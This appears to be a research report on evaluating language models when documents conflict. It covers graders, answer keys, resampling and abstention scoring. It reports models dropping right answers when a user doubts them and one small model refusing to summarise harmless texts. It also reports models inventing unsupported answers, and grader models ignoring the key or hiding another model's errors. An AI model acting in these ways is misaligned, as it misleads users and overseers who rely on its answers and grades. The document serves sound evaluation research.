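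If 1,000 prompts each have a 0.1% chance of producing a bad answer, a user who sends each prompt once has a 63% chance of getting at least one. But the prompts most likely to produce a bad answer matter most, and larger collections include worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that the worst prompt's probability of producing a bad answer rises predictably as the number of prompts grows. Each time that number grows tenfold, the negative logarithm of the probability shrinks by about the same factor.

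If the worst of 100 prompts triggers the behaviour in 1% of attempts and the worst of 1,000 does so in 10%, the negative natural logarithm of the probability has halved, from 4.6 to 2.3. Halving it again gives a forecast of 32% for the worst of 10,000 prompts, and halving it once more gives 56% for the worst of 100,000. In practice the researchers fit the curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test set, so the forecast is sensitive to which prompts the set includes.

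The researchers tested their forecasting method on behaviours such as giving instructions for dangerous chemicals. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes in their main misuse experiment, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts in that experiment were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a clean score on a few hundred prompts gives no forecast for a larger number.

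The method could help with conflicts that are already in the test. An assistant that omits a particular conflict from its answer once in 100 attempts will pass a single run 99% of the time, but repeated sampling would probably expose the failure. However, Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the prompts in use come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when the two differ. Extrapolating from 400 bridge questions whose documents agree will not predict how the assistant answers the question in which a notice is outnumbered by documents that contradict it, because that question is not a more extreme version of the others.

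Older work on software shows that testing can't practically confirm very low failure rates. Aircraft systems may need a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli calculated that a tester would expect to wait over a million years for a single failure at that rate, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Few uses of a chatbot require anything close to this reliability. To show that a model fails on under 1% of some class of conflicts, a tester needs 299 suitable cases and no failures. Running that many cases is a modest amount of work, but finding suitable ones is harder.

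### Whether adding conflict scenarios is enough

Developers should add conflict scenarios to their tests, and they can do so without making the tests larger. If 300 of the 1,000 items contain conflicts and the model passes everything, the upper bound on the failure rate for conflicts drops from 14% to 1%, while the bound for the 700 ordinary questions rises only to 0.4%. Developers should then report the two groups separately, and can weight them by how often each occurs in use. A model that always ignores outnumbered notices would fail any new items that contained them, and developers could reuse the items to check later versions.

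The new bound still applies only to conflicts like the 300. The quickest way to write such conflicts is to swap a name or a date in a passage, but conflicts made this way may be a poor guide to real disagreements. Liu and colleagues trained the model Phi-3 to find and ignore altered passages, then tested it on naturally conflicting search results. It gave the exact right answer to 38% of the conflicting questions, compared with 44% for a version trained without that instruction. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that real disagreements differ from passages in which someone has replaced a few names.

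It is better to draw the conflicts from real use. Jones and colleagues recommend using past queries or a small trial release to get representative prompts, but note that this data doesn't account for changes over time. Someone must also recognise the conflicts in the collected material, and in Gokul and colleagues' study, expert annotators missed more than half of the conflicts that involved three documents. A conflict that annotators miss goes into the test as an ordinary question, and its answer key may reflect only one side.

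Developers also add scenarios after something goes wrong, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose engineers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Engineers find and fix frequent faults first, so later repairs remove rarer faults and improve reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault. For example, a model trained to mention every disagreement may start warning users of conflicts between documents that agree, so the test also needs questions without conflicts.

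Some of the most useful test scenarios are difficult only briefly. A question about a bridge closure is hard in the morning, when the official notice contradicts the travel pages, and easy by evening if the pages have been updated. A developer can save the morning's documents and test every later model on them, but that covers only one conflict. The next closure may involve different sources, and users will ask the assistant about it before anyone has written a test for it.

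## Why a steady and confident answer can still be wrong

On the morning of a bridge closure, testers and users have no answer key, so they have to judge an answer by other signs. They can reword the question and see whether the answer changes, ask it several times and see whether the answers agree, or ask the model how sure it is. Suppose the haulier's assistant answers "open" however the question is phrased, gives the same answer five times out of five, and puts its confidence at 95%. A single mistake, such as counting two copies of a feed as two sources, could explain all of this, because the assistant would repeat it each time it read the same documents.

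A shared error is a wrong answer that recurs across rewordings and repeated samples because the same cause produces it each time. With scattered errors, the model is wrong on one attempt and right on the next, or wrong in a different way each time. Disagreement between attempts can reveal scattered errors, but shared errors cause little or no disagreement.

### What repetition catches

Repeating prompts does catch many failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a test from Google DeepMind, gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. On a single attempt, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When a model had to get all four variants right on every repeated attempt, the same five passed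 85.8% of families on average. Running each prompt only once would have missed the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time, which ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models.

If a model is right 97% of the time and makes its errors independently, it will get all sixteen attempts in a family right (four variants, four attempts each) in only 61% of families, because 0.97^16 is 0.61. The top five models did so in a much larger share of families with about the same number of errors, so their errors must have clustered in certain families. But none of these five models got all sixteen attempts wrong in any family.

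Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. Because the prompts were selected this way, the results would overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026) breaks this down further in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reporting that 31% involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and 23% involved miscounting objects. Misreading an image is a different problem from weighing two documents that disagree.

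### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer to a question with probability p. If it answers the question five times and the samples are independent, the chance that all five give that wrong answer is p^5.

| Chance of the wrong answer per sample | Chance that all five samples repeat it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

Five samples will nearly always expose an error that occurs half the time, but will usually miss one that occurs 95% of the time. Taking 20 samples lowers the chance that they all agree on the 95% error to 36%, but a typical result is then 19 wrong answers and one different answer. That looks like a correct answer with one slip, and a majority vote would choose the wrong answer.

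A check for agreement also changes the mix of errors that reach the user. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 80 it gives the right answer 95% of the time, and on ten it gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time. On the last ten it gives the right answer half the time and one wrong answer the other half. If the model answers each question once, about 18.5 answers will be wrong on average. If the developer keeps an answer only when five samples agree, about 70 answers remain and about eight of them are wrong. The error rate drops from 18.5% to 11.5%, but nearly all the remaining errors come from the ten questions on which the model repeats the same wrong answer, and users may trust those answers more because they passed the check.

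Answers to yes-or-no questions are more likely to match by chance. An assistant that picked "open" or "closed" at random would give five matching answers 6% of the time. If it picked at random from 100 possible names, it would almost never do so.

None of this matters much when a test includes the question and has a reliable answer key. A single run would then usually expose an error that occurs 95% of the time, while an error that occurs 5% of the time might take dozens of runs to find. Shared errors are hard to catch when the tester has no answer key and relies on agreement instead.

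### Grouping answers by meaning

Two sampled answers can have the same meaning in different words, such as "Yes, it is open" and "Lorries can cross today". Semantic entropy, a method from 2024, therefore groups sampled answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. If a share q of the samples falls into a group, that group contributes −q × ln(q), and the entropy is the sum over all groups. Five answers with five different meanings give 1.61, a three-to-two split gives 0.67, and five answers with one meaning give 0. The entropy is therefore 0 whenever all the samples give the same answer, even if that answer is wrong.

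Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, call methods that rely on repeated samples "structurally blind" to this case. They studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. At each step, these models compute probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word), and widely spread probabilities indicate uncertainty. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from these probabilities whether the final answer would be wrong. They gave it only the first 128 to 2,048 tokens of the reasoning, and then the whole text.

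For 14 of 23 combinations of model and test material, the opening of the model's reasoning predicted failure better than the whole text did. Thoria and colleagues interpret this as early commitment, meaning that the model settles on a wrong approach near the start and the rest of its reasoning adds only noise. They concluded that in the other nine, the model stayed uncertain throughout, so the whole text was the better guide. The opening's advantage was small, at 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they pooled the results. The opening did better in all 14 combinations, but this isn't independent confirmation because the researchers selected them for that.

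A model can also commit early to one wrong answer in one run and to a different one in the next. Thoria and colleagues mostly looked at a single run per question, so they couldn't tell whether an error would repeat. But for three of the combinations, they took 15 samples for each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Agreement among samples predicted failure better than signals from a single run in all three, including the one they had classed as early commitment. It scored about 0.78, against about 0.42 for the single-run signals (random guessing scores the same as the failure rate). Sampling will always miss a wrong answer that never varies, but this study does not show how often models give one.

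### Changing the words and changing the facts

An error can persist through any number of rewordings if its cause lies in the facts supplied or in how the model uses them. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of this kind in an older GPT-4 model. The researchers told the model how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is his sister too. They wrote four versions that differed only in the numbers and ran each one 60 times. GPT-4 was wrong nearly every time on one version and right nearly every time on another, whether the prompt was plain, encouraged careful thinking or required only a number.

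The model did have the basic skills. When the researchers asked simpler questions about the same family, such as how many girls there were in total, the models they tested got every version right. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 did better on the original question, but their accuracy still varied sharply with the numbers. Changing the numbers exposed GPT-4's weakness, which repeating the question or changing the instructions would not have done. The question contains no conflicting evidence, but its numbers are facts the model must use, like the travel pages in the bridge example.

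Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, ran a similar test on newer models. Riasat gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 the same table of gene statistics from lung cancer samples and ran each prompt ten times. The reference answers came from DESeq2, the statistics program that had produced the table. One prompt asked for the 20 most promising of 127 borderline genes. Each model returned its own list of 20 unchanged in all ten runs. Gemini's list matched the reference exactly, GPT-5.2's shared five genes with it, and Claude's shared none.

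Some of these results are weaker than they look. Riasat set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero, so the models' answers had little room to vary. The reference list ranked genes only by statistical significance, but the prompt also asked the models to consider the size of each gene's effect, so GPT-5.2's list may have reflected a fair reading of the prompt.

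Other errors in the study don't depend on how anyone ranks genes. When Riasat asked for a ranked list, Claude gave 20 gene names per run that did not appear in the table. Another prompt asked for genes that met a strict threshold, and none did. GPT-5.2 and Gemini correctly returned an empty list, but Claude scored zero, which implies that it listed genes anyway. A simple program could have caught both errors by checking the output against the table, but comparing the ten runs with one another would not have.

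The study also shows how a test of rewording can reward the wrong behaviour. Riasat describes two of the prompts as equivalent in meaning, but one called for weighing significance and effect size together, and the other for ranking mainly by effect size. Gemini's two lists shared only three of 20 genes, as one might expect if it followed both instructions, while Claude's two lists were identical. A tester who scored stability under rewording would have given Claude the highest possible score, even though it may have ignored the new instruction.

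### An audit of stated confidence

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, August 2026) reports an audit of the language model that Apple lets outside developers build into apps. The model runs on the user's device and is small, with about 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). An app may show the model's answers directly to the user, with no larger model or person checking them.

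On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100, but about 68% of its answers were wrong and given with a confidence of 80 or more. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly worse than chance, with a discrimination score of 0.47. A developer could not have fixed this by showing only the most confident answers, because the model was almost equally confident in all of them.

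The researchers then looked for other clues that a reader could see. They took 3,019 high-confidence short answers, of which 858 were right, and measured 15 features, including length, readability, hedging words, specific detail and stated confidence. A classifier trained on these features scored 0.55 at telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. Visible features were not much help with three other small models either, where the same method scored between 0.54 and 0.64.

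Pandey and colleagues also asked 110 questions with false premises, such as a question about a property of something that doesn't exist. Apple's model confidently invented an answer to 69% of them, and declined or challenged the premise in the other 31%. The three comparison models, Gemma, Llama and Ministral, did so for 26%, 13% and 7% of the questions, respectively, inventing answers with the same confidence. Apple's model also refused to summarise 18% of 310 harmless texts, none of which the other models refused. The summaries it did write were more faithful to the source than those of the other three models.

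Sampling worked much better than any clue in a single answer. The researchers drew five answers to each question and withheld the response when the answers disagreed. On 76 false-premise questions held back for this check, confidently invented answers fell from 57 (75%) to two (3%). On 103 factual questions, the percentages they report work out to 44 right and 59 wrong answers without the check. With it, the model gave 24 right and five wrong answers and left 74 questions unanswered. The check therefore removed more than nine in ten wrong answers, but also about 20 right ones. Of the 29 answers that passed, 17% were still wrong.

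The false-premise result was probably so good because invented details tend to vary from one answer to the next. A model asked for the height of a mountain that doesn't exist may make up a different number each time. The haulier's assistant doesn't need to invent anything, because two of its documents list the bridge as open and it can repeat that answer every time. A false premise is also an error in the question, whereas the bridge example involves documents that contradict each other. The drop from 75% to 3% and the other rates from this small model don't show how well sampling would work on conflicting documents in a larger one.

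### Asking "Are you sure?"

Users often challenge an answer instead of asking the question again. Saadat and Nemzer (2026) tested such challenges in *Certainty robustness*, using 200 maths and reasoning questions that each had a single correct answer. They replied "Are you sure?" to each first answer and recorded whether the second answer was right.

| Model | Right at first | Of these, wrong after the challenge | Wrong at first | Of these, right after the challenge |
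|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 69 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 31 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 67 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 127 | 12 |

Gemini's changes were mostly improvements. GPT-5.2 gave up more than half of its right answers and corrected only six of its 67 wrong ones, so a user who assumed a changed answer had been wrong would usually have been misled. All four models failed to correct most of their wrong answers after the challenge. The study does not report whether they repeated the same wrong answer or switched to another wrong one.

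The wording of the challenge also mattered. When Saadat and Nemzer replied "You are wrong!" instead, Claude abandoned 93 of its 131 right answers and GPT-5.2 abandoned 30. Neither reply gives any information about the problem, so these changes show how the models respond to a doubtful user. A model may keep its answer only because it rarely backs down, or abandon an answer that was right.

Saadat and Nemzer also asked each model to rate its confidence from 1 to 100, then added the rating to the model's score if the answer was right and subtracted it if wrong. They treat a positive total as a sign that a model is more confident when it is right, and Gemini had the highest total, 13,795. But a model with Gemini's accuracy that rated its confidence at 100 every time would have scored 13,800 (169 × 100 minus 31 × 100). Gemini may have been less sure of its wrong answers, but we can't tell from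 this total.

### Whether errors about conflicts scatter

None of these experiments tested a model on conflicting documents, so they do not show how often errors about conflicting evidence are shared. There is little direct evidence. In Nazzal's medical study, the five errors on competing signs came from only three case descriptions, so at least one case must have gone wrong in more than one prompt version, but three cases are too few to estimate a rate.

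If a model follows a fixed habit, such as siding with the majority of documents or with the first one it reads, its errors should persist when testers reword or repeat the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found such a habit in Qwen3.8-27B, which ignored the sources' track records. If a model has no strong habit and the evidence is close to balanced, its answers may vary from one attempt to the next.

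Whether the haulier can discover the problem by asking again depends on how often the assistant's answer changes. If it answers "open" 60% of the time and "closed" 40% of the time, five answers will all agree only 9% of the time, so asking again will usually reveal the problem. If it answers "open" 95% of the time, five answers will all be "open" 77% of the time, even with the authority's closure notice among the documents on every attempt.

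## How answer keys and graders hide the conflict

If the developer adds the haulier's question to the test suite, with the official notice and both travel pages, the assistant can answer "Yes, it is open" and still pass. The grader may check only that some document supports the answer, and two of them do. Or the grader may be a language model that reads the same three documents and makes the same mistake. And if the score gives no credit for answering "the sources disagree", a developer who tunes the assistant to raise its score will make it more likely to pick a side.

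### Support from any one document

Long answers contain many claims, so testers often grade them one claim at a time. FActScore, a method from 2023, splits an answer into claims and reports the share that the reference documents support. *ConflictScore* points out that FActScore treats the documents as a single source, so a claim passes if any of them supports it. The answer "Yes, it is open" would score a perfect 1.0 if one document supported it, even if another contradicted it.

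*ConflictScore* introduces a measure of the same name that checks each document separately. A language model first splits the answer into claims. It then compares every claim with every document and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A claim is conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The measure produces two scores, and lower is better for both:

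count score = conflicted claims ÷ all claims

ratio score = the average, over all claims, of contradicting documents ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents)

In the paper's main example, an answer contains six claims, each with at least one supporting document, so the older method gives it 1.0. Four of the claims also have a contradicting document, so the count score is 4/6, or 0.67. The ratio score is 0.38.

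"Yes, it is open" is a single claim with two documents for it and one against, so its count score is 1.0, the worst possible, and its ratio score is 0.33. The measure exposes the conflict that the older method hid, but it doesn't show which side is right. "No, it is closed" gets a worse ratio score, 0.67, even though it is the likelier answer by nearly five to one if the travel pages copied one feed. *ConflictScore* acknowledges that its measure treats all documents as equally reliable. The count score also misses answers made up entirely of claims that every document contradicts. Those claims don't count as conflicted, so the answer gets a count score of 0. Only the ratio score, which would be 1.0, reveals the problem.

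To test the labelling step, the developers assembled ConflictBench from 2,293 items in existing datasets, 1,280 of which contain a conflict. Gemini-3.5-Flash, used as the labeller, found 90% of the real conflicts, and 98% of the conflicts it reported were real. Together, these figures give an F1 score of 0.94.

However, many of the conflict-free items were easy. In four of the five datasets, the developers made these items by combining one supporting document with two random documents about other questions. The fifth uses real web pages on disputed topics, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. Gemini wrongly reported a conflict in 16% of that dataset's conflict-free items and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 29%, though there were only 79 such items.

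The answer key was also unreliable. The developers audited 50 errors and found that 28 came from faulty labels in the key. One label marked a passage about sports that applied to join the Olympics in 2008, such as karate and squash, as support for the claim that surfing would be added. Of the other 22 errors, 11 involved a document that contradicted itself. The audit covered only cases where the labeller and the key disagreed, so it would have missed any wrong labels that the labeller had agreed with.

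### Whether hedging would earn a good score

*ConflictScore* then used the measure to grade models. It gave each model conflicting web pages on 100 topics and asked for a three-paragraph report on each topic. One prompt only requested the report, a second asked the model to hedge and consider all perspectives, and a third gave detailed rules for hedging and naming sources. The table shows the average count scores.

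| Model | Plain request | Brief request to hedge | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

The instructions barely changed the GPT scores, and the most detailed version made Qwen's worse. The models may have continued to take sides, but the developers suggest that the scores may instead depend on how the labeller splits a report into claims. "Some pages list the bridge as open, while the authority lists it as closed" could count as one balanced claim. If the labeller splits it in two, each half has documents for and against it, and a fair report scores as badly as a one-sided one. Instructions to name sources may produce more sentences that split this way, so the table is weak evidence about whether the models hedged.

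An answer can also get a good score by hedging everything. The labeller must count a document as supporting a claim if it supports any part of the claim. All three documents would therefore support "The bridge may be open or closed", and the answer would score 0 on both measures. It would score just as well if every document listed the bridge as open. The developers compared this rule with a stricter one on 100 ConflictBench items and found similar accuracy at detecting conflicts, but the comparison didn't include answers that hedge everything. Testers who use these measures therefore also need a score that marks down needless hedging.

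The measure helped models correct themselves. The developers gave four models two-option questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, along with ten search results for each question. When the measure found a conflict in a model's first answer, they described the conflict to the model and asked it to reconsider. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0% for Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, compared with 86.8% when the prompt only told it to watch for conflicts. Where the measure had found a conflict, Gemini corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed five of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. The other three models gained between 1.0 and 2.4 points. One model gave up the right answer, that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, because several pages described chewing it as illegal.

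### When "I don't know" earns nothing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can never gain by abstaining under this scoring. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, stating it in the test's instructions, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. "I don't know" still earns 0. The average score for answering is then

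p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, and with 90% it is 9. For 75% the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.

The penalty makes a large difference in the haulier's question. With even starting odds, the bridge had a 54% chance of being closed if the travel pages were independent and an 83% chance if they had copied one feed. The table gives the average score for answering "closed".

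| Chance the bridge is closed | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 0.54 | 0.09 | −0.83 | −3.57 |
| 83% | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.30 | −0.74 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, a flat "closed" is the best response in both rows. Even "open", which has a 17% chance of being right in the second row, beats "I don't know". With a penalty of 3, the model should answer only if it has reason to think the pages share a source.

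Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate answers from 1 to 10, and its rubric may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts. The researchers conclude that this scoring helps explain why models keep presenting guesses as fact, since developers train and select models to do well on the tests. They argue that separate hallucination tests won't change this as long as the main tests reward guessing.

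That conclusion is an argument from incentives, but some experimental evidence supports the idea that rewards matter. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training in which "I don't know" earned a separate reward. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. However, these rewards were given during training, while a test score affects a model only if its developer acts on it.

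Penalties also can't correct a model that misjudges its own confidence. If the haulier's assistant is 95% sure the bridge is open, it will answer "open" at any of the penalties in the table. If that answer is wrong, the penalty at least makes the error more visible in the total score, provided the answer key is right.

Giving credit for "I don't know" does not fully suit a conflict either, because that reply, like "Yes, it is open", does not tell the haulier about the closure notice. To reward the more useful reply, which reports the conflict, the answer key needs a separate entry for "the sources conflict", and the grader needs to check that the assistant reported what each source listed.

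### Medical questions with no right option

Multiple-choice tests usually guarantee that one of the options is right, so a model never has to reject them all. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) removed that guarantee. They took questions from two medical exam sets and a collection of real clinical cases published by the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. In some versions they kept the right answer and varied the number of wrong options beside it. In others they replaced the right answer with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". They collected more than 2.6 million responses from 17 models.

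Each extra wrong option lowered accuracy, and it usually lowered the abstention rate more. On the clinical cases, GPT-5.2's abstention rate fell three to four times as fast as its accuracy. With three wrong options and no right one, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time and GPT-4o about 30% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When offered "I don't know" instead, GPT-5.2 chose it in only 25% of cases, and it chose "I need assistance" in 20%.

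Guo and colleagues call the gap between a model's accuracy and its abstention rate the "humility deficit". In the Gemma and Llama families, this gap generally grew with model size because larger models got better at finding right answers without getting equally good at rejecting wrong ones. The ordinary versions of these tests would have shown only the improvement in accuracy.

In another version, the researchers offered both "None of the above" and "I don't know", again with no right answer. On average, models chose "I don't know" 5% to 9% of the time, depending on the question set, and a wrong medical answer 52% to 71% of the time. Adding "I don't know" raised GPT-5.2's rate of wrong choices on the clinical cases by 3 percentage points, though it lowered the rate by 2 points on one of the exam sets. So a tester can't assume that a model will abstain when it should just because the test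 allows it to.

The low abstention rates may reflect false confidence as much as a failure to report doubt, since a model that treats a wrong option as correct has no reason to choose "I don't know". The main results also come from prompts that allowed only a one-token answer. When models could write out their reasoning first, average abstention rose by 2.4 to 8.5 points. The questions lacked a right option but did not contain conflicting evidence, so the rates can't be applied to the haulier's question.

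### Graders that overrule the answer key

When answers are full sentences, testers often use a language model to compare them with the key. This generally works well on ordinary questions. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports one error in a manual check of 30 verdicts by Gemini-2.5-Flash. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the key was about the cast of the 2003 film. The tested model answered that the boy and girl in the story have no names, and the grader marked this correct using its own knowledge instead of the key. The answer was reasonable because the question was unclear. With only 30 verdicts checked, the true error rate could be as high as about 15%.

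Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested how graders respond when the answer key contradicts what they learned in training. They replaced the right answer in each key with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then gave the grader one answer that matched the new key and one that matched the old. A grader following instructions should pass the first and fail the second. The table shows how often four of the 13 graders gave the correct verdict on a set of science questions.

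| Grader | Original key | Replaced key |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

GPT-4o and the plain Qwen model did no better than a grader that failed every answer, which would score 50%. Their most common mistake was to reject answers that matched the replacement key. When Lee and colleagues instead replaced the key with the grader's own answer, the drop almost disappeared, which suggests that the graders could do the task but relied on their own knowledge over the key.

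More direct instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss of accuracy on the same questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. GPT-5's accuracy dropped only slightly, which is more encouraging. A tester can run the same check on any grader before relying on it.

Since the replaced answers were false, a grader that overruled them was factually correct. In an ordinary test, such a grader could pass a good answer that a faulty key would fail. But the grader's own knowledge can be out of date. If the key names Andy Burnham as prime minister and the grader's training ended before July 2026, it might wrongly pass DeepSeek's "Keir Starmer". Lee and colleagues found that graders followed the key more closely on fast-changing facts, so this risk may be smaller than their science results suggest. The risk is greatest in tests that deliberately alter a fact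 to see whether a model will follow the supplied text, because a grader that overrules the key could fail the models that followed the text and pass those that ignored it.

### Graders that pick a side themselves

A grader probably knows nothing about the haulier's bridge from training, so it has to rely on the documents. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) examined how language models judge claims when the evidence points both ways. The material included 150 claims from the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC, whose annotators had labelled the evidence for these claims as conflicting. The models received the evidence the annotators had collected, so none could have missed a side through a poor search.

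The list of allowed verdicts made the largest difference. When a panel of three models could choose only "supports", "refutes" or "not enough evidence", the majority chose "supports" or "refutes" for 88.7% of the conflicting claims. Adding "conflicting" to the list cut this to 18.7%. A tester whose grading form lacks this option will therefore record most conflicting claims as supported or refuted.

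Newer models still picked a side when the fourth verdict, "conflicting", was available. Mistral Small 4 did so on 21.3% of the conflicting claims, GPT-5.6 Terra on 29.3%, Claude Sonnet 5 on 30.0% and gpt-oss-120b on 48.0%. These rates come from a prompt with a long explanation of the "conflicting" verdict, an instruction not to reduce such cases to one side, and three examples. With a neutral prompt that only named the four verdicts, the rates rose to between 59% and 64%.

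The models could often recognise the conflict when asked about it directly. For each claim where a model had wrongly picked a side, Xu asked the same model, in a new conversation, whether the evidence both supported and contradicted the claim. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of 44 claims and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45, and both quoted a passage for each side. On claims where they had correctly picked a side, they answered yes only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time. The other two models failed the checks Xu had set in advance for this method, so their results are inconclusive. For the two that passed, a tester could have the grader answer a direct question about conflict before it gives a verdict. But listing the evidence on each side first did not solve the problem. In 18 of the 27 cases where GPT-5.6 Terra did this and still picked a side, it had listed opposing evidence.

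The failure may be smaller than the AVeriTeC labels suggest. One claim is that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a caution about patients with lung disease wearing N-95 masks for long periods. The panel chose "refutes" with an average confidence of 96%. This counts as an error under the label, though many readers would accept that verdict on the claim as worded. Xu planned an independent check of the labels but did not complete it. The models also tended to pick a side when the label was "not enough evidence", so they don't do this only when the evidence conflicts.

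The study had these models judge claims, not grade another model's answers. But a grader that reads documents this way could easily pass an answer that takes one side. Suppose a tested model wrongly picks a side on 30 of 100 conflicts, and the grader misses 30% of conflicts. If their mistakes are independent, the grader catches 21 of the 30 failures and passes nine. If the grader misses the same 30 conflicts that the tested model got wrong, it passes all 30 answers, and the test shows no failures. The second result is a particular risk when a developer uses the same model to answer and to grade.

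A panel of different models reduces this risk only if they make different mistakes. If three graders each erred independently on 28% of conflicts, a majority vote would be wrong about 19% of the time, close to the 18.7% that Xu found. All three would agree in only about 11% of those wrong verdicts, but in Xu's panel they agreed in 14 of 27, or 52%. The models may share a tendency to pick a side, or some cases may have been hard or wrongly labelled, which would affect all three at once.

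In the other 13 cases, one model had declined to pick a side and the other two outvoted it. A stricter rule, under which a single "conflicting" vote decides the verdict, lowered the panel's error rate on conflicts from 18.7% to 10.0%. But it also lowered accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence from 78% to 67%, because it let one mistaken vote override two correct ones. A tester could instead send split votes to a person, who would see the 13 outvoted cases but not the 14 unanimous errors.

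## What experiments with conflicting evidence have found

When researchers give language models conflicting evidence, many models still return a single answer without mentioning the conflict. Some of the newest models catch nearly every contradiction that researchers plant in engineering problems, but the wording of the answer form can affect how often a model reports one. It is harder to say whether models become less confident when evidence conflicts, because most of these experiments record only the model's answer.

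### Whether confidence falls when sources disagree

The oldest of these experiments, by Chen and colleagues in 2022, did measure confidence. They tested Fusion-in-Decoder, a question-answering system that reads up to 100 Wikipedia passages and writes a short answer. For questions the system had answered correctly, they replaced the right answer in some of the passages with a wrong one of the same type. For example, in a passage about when the Buffalo Bills last won their division, they changed "1995" to "1936". On average, about 17 of the 100 passages contained the right answer, and the researchers changed a quarter, half, three quarters or all of those passages.

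The researchers measured confidence partly with a separate program trained to estimate the probability that an answer was right. Confidence in the original answer fell for 57% of questions, whether they changed a quarter of the passages or all of them. On a second set of questions, the share rose from 74% when they changed a quarter to 78% when they changed all. These figures show how often confidence fell but not how far, so changing more passages may have caused larger drops.

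The system may have missed the disagreement because it relied on only a few passages. In one experiment, researchers kept the right answer in the three passages the system weighted most and changed it in the other 14 or so. The system gave the original answer 69% of the time and the replacement 12% of the time.

Fusion-in-Decoder is far less capable than current models. Nazzal's small medical study found that conflicts had no detectable effect on gpt-4.1-nano's confidence, but there is little other evidence about how they affect the confidence of Fusion-in-Decoder's successors.

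### Planted contradictions and natural ones

A system that learns to spot swapped names and dates may miss disagreements that arise naturally. Chen and colleagues trained versions of their confidence program to withhold an answer when the passages supported more than one. One version learned from passages with deliberately swapped names and dates, another from ambiguous questions with passages that answered different readings, and a third from questions whose answers differed between the 2018 and 2021 editions of Wikipedia.

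| Conflicts used in training | Score on planted swaps | Score on ambiguous questions | Score on old and new pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted swaps | 98.6% | 13.6% | 28.6% |
| Ambiguous questions | 42.2% | 87.9% | 79.8% |
| Old and new pages | 37.2% | 40.4% | 92.9% |
| All three | 98.2% | 54.5% | 72.6% |

The version trained on planted swaps was nearly perfect on new swaps but very poor on the other conflicts, even though it had about seven times as many training examples as the version trained on ambiguous questions.

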